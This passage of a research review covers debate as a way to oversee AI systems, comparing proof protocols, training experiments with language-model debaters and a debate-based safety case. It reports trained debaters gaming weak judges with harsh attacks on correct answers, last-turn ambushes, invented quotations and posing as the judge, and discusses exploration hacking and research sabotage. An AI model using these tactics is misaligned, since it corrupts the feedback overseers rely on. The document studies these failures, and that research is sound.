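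The methods suit different tasks. The single-prover protocol needs a full description of the computation before it begins, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice choose how to break down her claim as the debate proceeds. Their weighted choice can also be more efficient than checking entries uniformly. If Alice counts 66 of 99 papers as support and is wrong about 17 of them, Bob finds a false assertion 17% of the time by picking uniformly from all 99 papers and 26% of the time by picking only from the 66.

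Chen and colleagues also cover computations that aren't robust, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge makes a single query at a random point to check that the two polynomials agree with the oracle. As in the older one-prover proofs, a random point almost always exposes even one wrong answer. Anyone can extend a database, such as a copy of the web, to a polynomial. But calculating the extension at a random point generally requires every entry in the database, so the judge needs a trusted source for that one value.

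### The protocols compared

Protocols that work with less computing power cover fewer problems or require more of the argument:

| Protocol | Problems covered | Power of the debaters | Play assumed | What the judge must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | PSPACE | Unbounded | The side with the right answer follows a winning strategy | A polynomial-time algorithm that suits the problem and never errs |
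| Debate with cross-examination (2020) | At least NEXP | Unbounded | An honest Alice has a winning strategy; an honest Bob knows how Alice's copies answer and gives the best reply | As in 2018, with access to copies of the debaters |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Problems that a feasible computation with human judgements can solve, or whose solutions it can check | Feasible for the honest side, unlimited for the opponent | The honest side follows a winning strategy and predicts human judgement exactly | A fast program with access to people whose answers, or chances of each answer, are fixed |
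| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Problems with stable arguments whose subclaims Alice can answer | Feasible for Alice, a larger but limited amount for Bob | Alice commits to a nearly optimal strategy and Bob gives a nearly best reply; the guarantee is an average over questions | Correct about the final small questions, with a trusted source of random draws |
| Debate with few bits read (February 2026) | PSPACE, plus a short hint for each question length | Unbounded | As in 2018 | A known circuit that reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* |
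| Single-prover proofs (July 2026) | Robust computations, or any feasible computation whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Feasible for an honest prover; some versions also limit a cheating one | The honest prover computes correctly; there is no rival | A program that knows the computation, tosses coins and gets correct answers to its spot checks |
| Random checks of stable arguments (October 2026) | The same stable problems as prover-estimator debate | Feasible for the honest side, unlimited for a liar | An honest Alice answers every subclaim correctly; Bob follows a fixed random rule; the guarantee covers each question | Correct about the final small questions, with a sound rule for combining subclaims |

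## From 2018 to 2026: trained debaters compared with optimal ones

The theorems describe debaters who follow a winning strategy or something close to one. Researchers have compared this ideal with real play since 2018, first by searching a very small game and later by training language models to debate. None of the trained debaters came close to optimal play, and several learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Each experiment is relevant to only some of the theorems' assumptions, and a wrong verdict can be the judge's fault as easily as a debater's.

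### Strong play before a weak judge

The original proposal contains the experiment closest to optimal play. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random from the non-zero ones, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two debaters who saw the whole image argued, one for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until each had revealed three, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated as more likely. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

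These debaters had no training. Before each move, a search program sampled 10,000 lines of play and ran the judge on each to see who would win. A debater with this access doesn't have to predict the judge's decision, so the search is a practical approximation of backward induction.

The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate on random pixels, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time. These comparisons slightly overstate debate's advantage, because the judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels but between only two in a debate. In another version, the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten was wrong. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

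The dishonest debater still won on about one image in nine. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, for example calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably responsible. The debaters could reveal only non-zero pixels, so the honest one couldn't show that part of an 8 was missing. Better play wouldn't fix this, because the theorem requires a judge and rules under which the honest debater has a winning strategy. Imperfect search explains some of the other losses. Averaging three searches for each lie, instead of using one, raised the honest debater's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9%.

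Exhaustive search is infeasible when each move is a paragraph of text, so later researchers trained the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. On 433 questions, training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Refutation played little part in this gain, since the judge was no more accurate when a second round let the debaters answer each other. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, which gave the judge more evidence. In the theorems, by contrast, the honest debater wins by finding the false step in the opponent's argument.

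### A critic that attacks correct answers

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, but in July 2026 another team reported training in which the first debater chose its own answer, as in the 2018 proposal. This debater, the proposer, solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge accepted or rejected it. In a longer version, the proposer could reply, and the critic then had the last word. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and it never saw the true answers.

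The proposer's accuracy on new problems improved, ending up higher than after training without a critic but lower than after training on the true answers. But after about 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language without finding a real mistake. It had also learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same trend appeared more slowly with a stronger judge, which was the same model as the debaters.

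The proposer was able to improve while the judge got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average, so training makes them more common even though the judge rejects most of them.

The team attributed the critic's behaviour to two rules, which rewarded it for every rejection and let it speak last. In the theorem, Bob also gains only when Alice's claim fails, but this incentive is harmless because the judge never accepts a false objection.

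The plotted results came from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic. These results are therefore better evidence that a critic can learn to exploit a judge than that debate beats other training methods.

### Searching a sample of the game tree

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, asked in 2026 whether the critic needs to improve at all. Its researchers trained no models. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge scored every finished debate. The ideal calculation is then

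max over solutions of (min over critiques of the judge's score for the solution)

The method is backward induction on a small sample of the full tree. The researchers varied each side's strength by changing the number of randomly drawn options, such as ten, from which it chose the best. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debaters' model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and cost roughly $500.

The experiments used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. In programming, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic, but adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further in programming and on the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Letting the critic choose its most damaging critique, instead of using a random one, made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

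With so few questions, the margins of error are too wide to show that improving the critic is useless. The questions may also have been too easy, since a random critique often sufficed. If only one critique in 1,000 identifies the real flaw, a sample of 50 critiques will miss it about 95% of the time, so perfect play within the sample can be far from optimal play in the full game.

### Debate training and reward hacking

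Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens over a long training run in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a judge model's verdicts as the reward for training another model. It often leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

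Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both debaters, Alice and Bob, on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote a short critique. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. For comparison, the team also trained Alice without Bob, and with the true answers in place of the judge.

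| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. Kenton and colleagues value this stability more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

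They scored the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.69. If the judge later accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, Alice's reward rises from 69% to 93% but the coefficient falls to 0.33. In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily without Bob and held up for much longer with him.

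Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs that used different word limits or prompts. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Alice also learned more slowly in debate because they cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained her on only about half of each batch. This slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

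In early runs without a word limit, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they rule out objections that need more space. With these limits, Bob pointed out real gaps, but he quibbled over the wording of problems and rarely conceded. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode it.

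Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to attack it as hard as he can. They are still uneasy about his tactics, which included writing in capital letters and claiming "catastrophic" flaws. If developers have to limit Bob so that he doesn't fool the judge, they may also stop him from exposing subtle errors.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the July experiment had used problems that were too easy. Its starting model could already solve most of them, and they think this led the team to restrict the model's reasoning. Their own model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. Contrary to Arcadia Alignment's result, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic in their preliminary runs, so they concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible,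 because a fixed critic may be good enough when Alice picks the best of 20 solutions but fail when she has thousands of training steps to learn its weaknesses.

### Had the debaters reached an equilibrium?

Steady rewards don't show that self-play has converged, because both debaters may still be changing in ways that cancel out. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. If Bob was still improving, the later versions should have beaten the same Alice more often. By this measure, Bob stopped consistently improving after about a quarter of the run and Alice after about 40%. They found no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

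This is evidence that training had levelled off, but not that either debater was playing well. The test used opponents from the same run, whereas a winning strategy has to beat every opponent. Another experiment suggests that Bob had room to improve. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for matching the true answers, but learned very slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could therefore often learn to identify wrong solutions without learning how to convince this judge that they were wrong. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for him to learn from, or too hard to change.

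The team also tested a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its visible output limited to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob then made the verdicts more accurate and brought Alice's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. But Bob bluffed and invented quotations, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. An extra turn can evidently help even when neither debater argues as the theorems assume.

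Prover-estimator debate has done much worse in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play it on questions about long stories. Stronger commercial models supplied the correct judgements at the end of each debate. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth, broadly following the protocol's recommendation to update the estimator more often.

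With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that ordinary training may be unable to find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards, any of which could stop a prover from learning. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle. We can learn little about the equilibrium from a prover that barely changes, because such a prover never gets near it. The result still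 shows that a sound theorem and rewards that match it aren't enough to make training work.

### Judges that make mistakes

Unlike the theorem's judge, real judges often accept the critic's claims without checking them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without any training. A strong model solved a problem, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

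*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, reports that debate improved verdicts for five of eight combinations of models and subject, compared with letting the solver argue alone. On visual puzzles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the gain was about 14 percentage points with right and wrong solutions weighted equally. But when the critic was mistaken, the judge often agreed with it. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Rebuttals added almost nothing. The critic in this game could agree with the solver, so the results are better evidence of how judges use a second opinion than of zero-sum play.

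Human judges can start with false beliefs about the topic of a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. When groups of judges combined their verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

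A coin toss would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a real improvement, but it is still very far from the accuracy of an error-free judge. Among AI judges, in one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The debaters weren't specially trained to persuade, so these figures don't show how accurate the judges would be with debaters trained to exploit them.

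Errors may do more damage in training than in a single debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models how a learner improves with the help of debaters. It finds that even slight noise in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately, and that cooperating debaters can sometimes teach better than opposing ones. The PSPACE theorem doesn't address either finding because it doesn't model learning.

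### Why accuracy can't test the theorem

The PSPACE theorem's guarantee applies only if the judge never errs and the honest debater follows a winning strategy. Neither condition held in these experiments, so the theorem is compatible with any level of accuracy they might have found. Neither the increase from 72.6% to 74.7% nor a critic that talks a judge out of correct answers can therefore confirm or refute it.

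The games were also much shorter than those in the theorem. Even with perfect players and a perfect judge, a solution followed by one critique reaches only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and adding a rebuttal reaches the third. Most of these games didn't narrow the dispute to something easy to check. Kenton and colleagues point out that a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so even after Bob had found a flaw, their judge might have to solve the problem to know who should win.

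The theorem is about verdicts, but training studies often measure the proposer's answers. In the July experiment, the answers improved while the verdicts got worse. Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to optimal play, such as the extra quotations in the 2024 study. Researchers can test whether the assumptions hold for particular debaters and judges only if they first state those assumptions in a measurable form.

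### Turning optimal play into premises

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute did this in 2025 in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. They make four main claims:

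1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

"Approximate global equilibrium" replaces optimal play. It is an approximate Nash equilibrium in which no debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy, including ones the debaters have never tried. At a local equilibrium, small changes don't help, but a very different strategy might. The second claim covers the judge and the structure of the debate. The fourth allows for some mistakes. An error rate of 1% over 1,000 actions permits about ten bad actions on average, so the developers would have to show that sabotage requires many more than ten.

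The institute's researchers break the first two claims into smaller premises and suggest evidence for each. The last column compares these with the results available by December 2026.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with feasible computing power can be in equilibrium | A proof | A proof for prover-estimator debate, with no efficient way to find the estimator |
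| Training has converged | Rewards level off and the outputs look reasonable | Both debaters levelled off in Kenton and colleagues' runs, but Bob's arguments were often poor |
| The debaters have not missed much better strategies | A guarantee that training explored enough | None |
| Debate gives nearly the same answer as examining the whole tree | A proof that deals with obfuscated arguments | A proof for stable arguments; Guan and Hou did not test obfuscation |
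| The judgements at the ends of the tree are accurate | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Mixed results for people and AI judges |
| Small errors do not change the final answer | Not yet known | None from these experiments |

The third premise is the hardest to check. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. Suppose Alice gives a false answer that only one objection can defeat, and Bob could find this objection but never raises it in training. Alice wins every time, both rewards stop changing, and the run looks as if it has converged. The institute's researchers call this exploration hacking if Bob avoids the objection on purpose so that training won't reinforce it. Training could also get stuck this way by accident.

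An exploration guarantee would be evidence that neither debater is passing up a large reward. Developers would only have to find out whether a model could be scoring much higher, not whether it is scheming. One proposed test freezes Alice and keeps training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back a much better way of playing. Another test takes many samples from a trusted model and checks whether the best of them would earn much more than the trained debater does. Arcadia Alignment's search over 50 critiques uses a similar method, but both would miss a strategy too rare to appear in the sample. Other proposals look inside the network for signs of unexplored strategies.

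In one experiment that touches on this premise, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice, a model, to give wrong answers, but training for reward soon taught the model to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that follows a bad instruction still tries other answers now and then, and training can reinforce the ones that win, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model deliberately avoids those answers.

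Exploration helps only if the reward is reliable. When Bob could write as much as he liked, he found a highly rewarded strategy of overwhelming the judge with words. A guarantee that he had explored every option would have made the result worse. The institute's researchers therefore need the premises about the judge to hold before exploration can help. They wrote in 2025 that they did not know how to get a robust exploration guarantee, and that the whole argument was not strong with the techniques then available.
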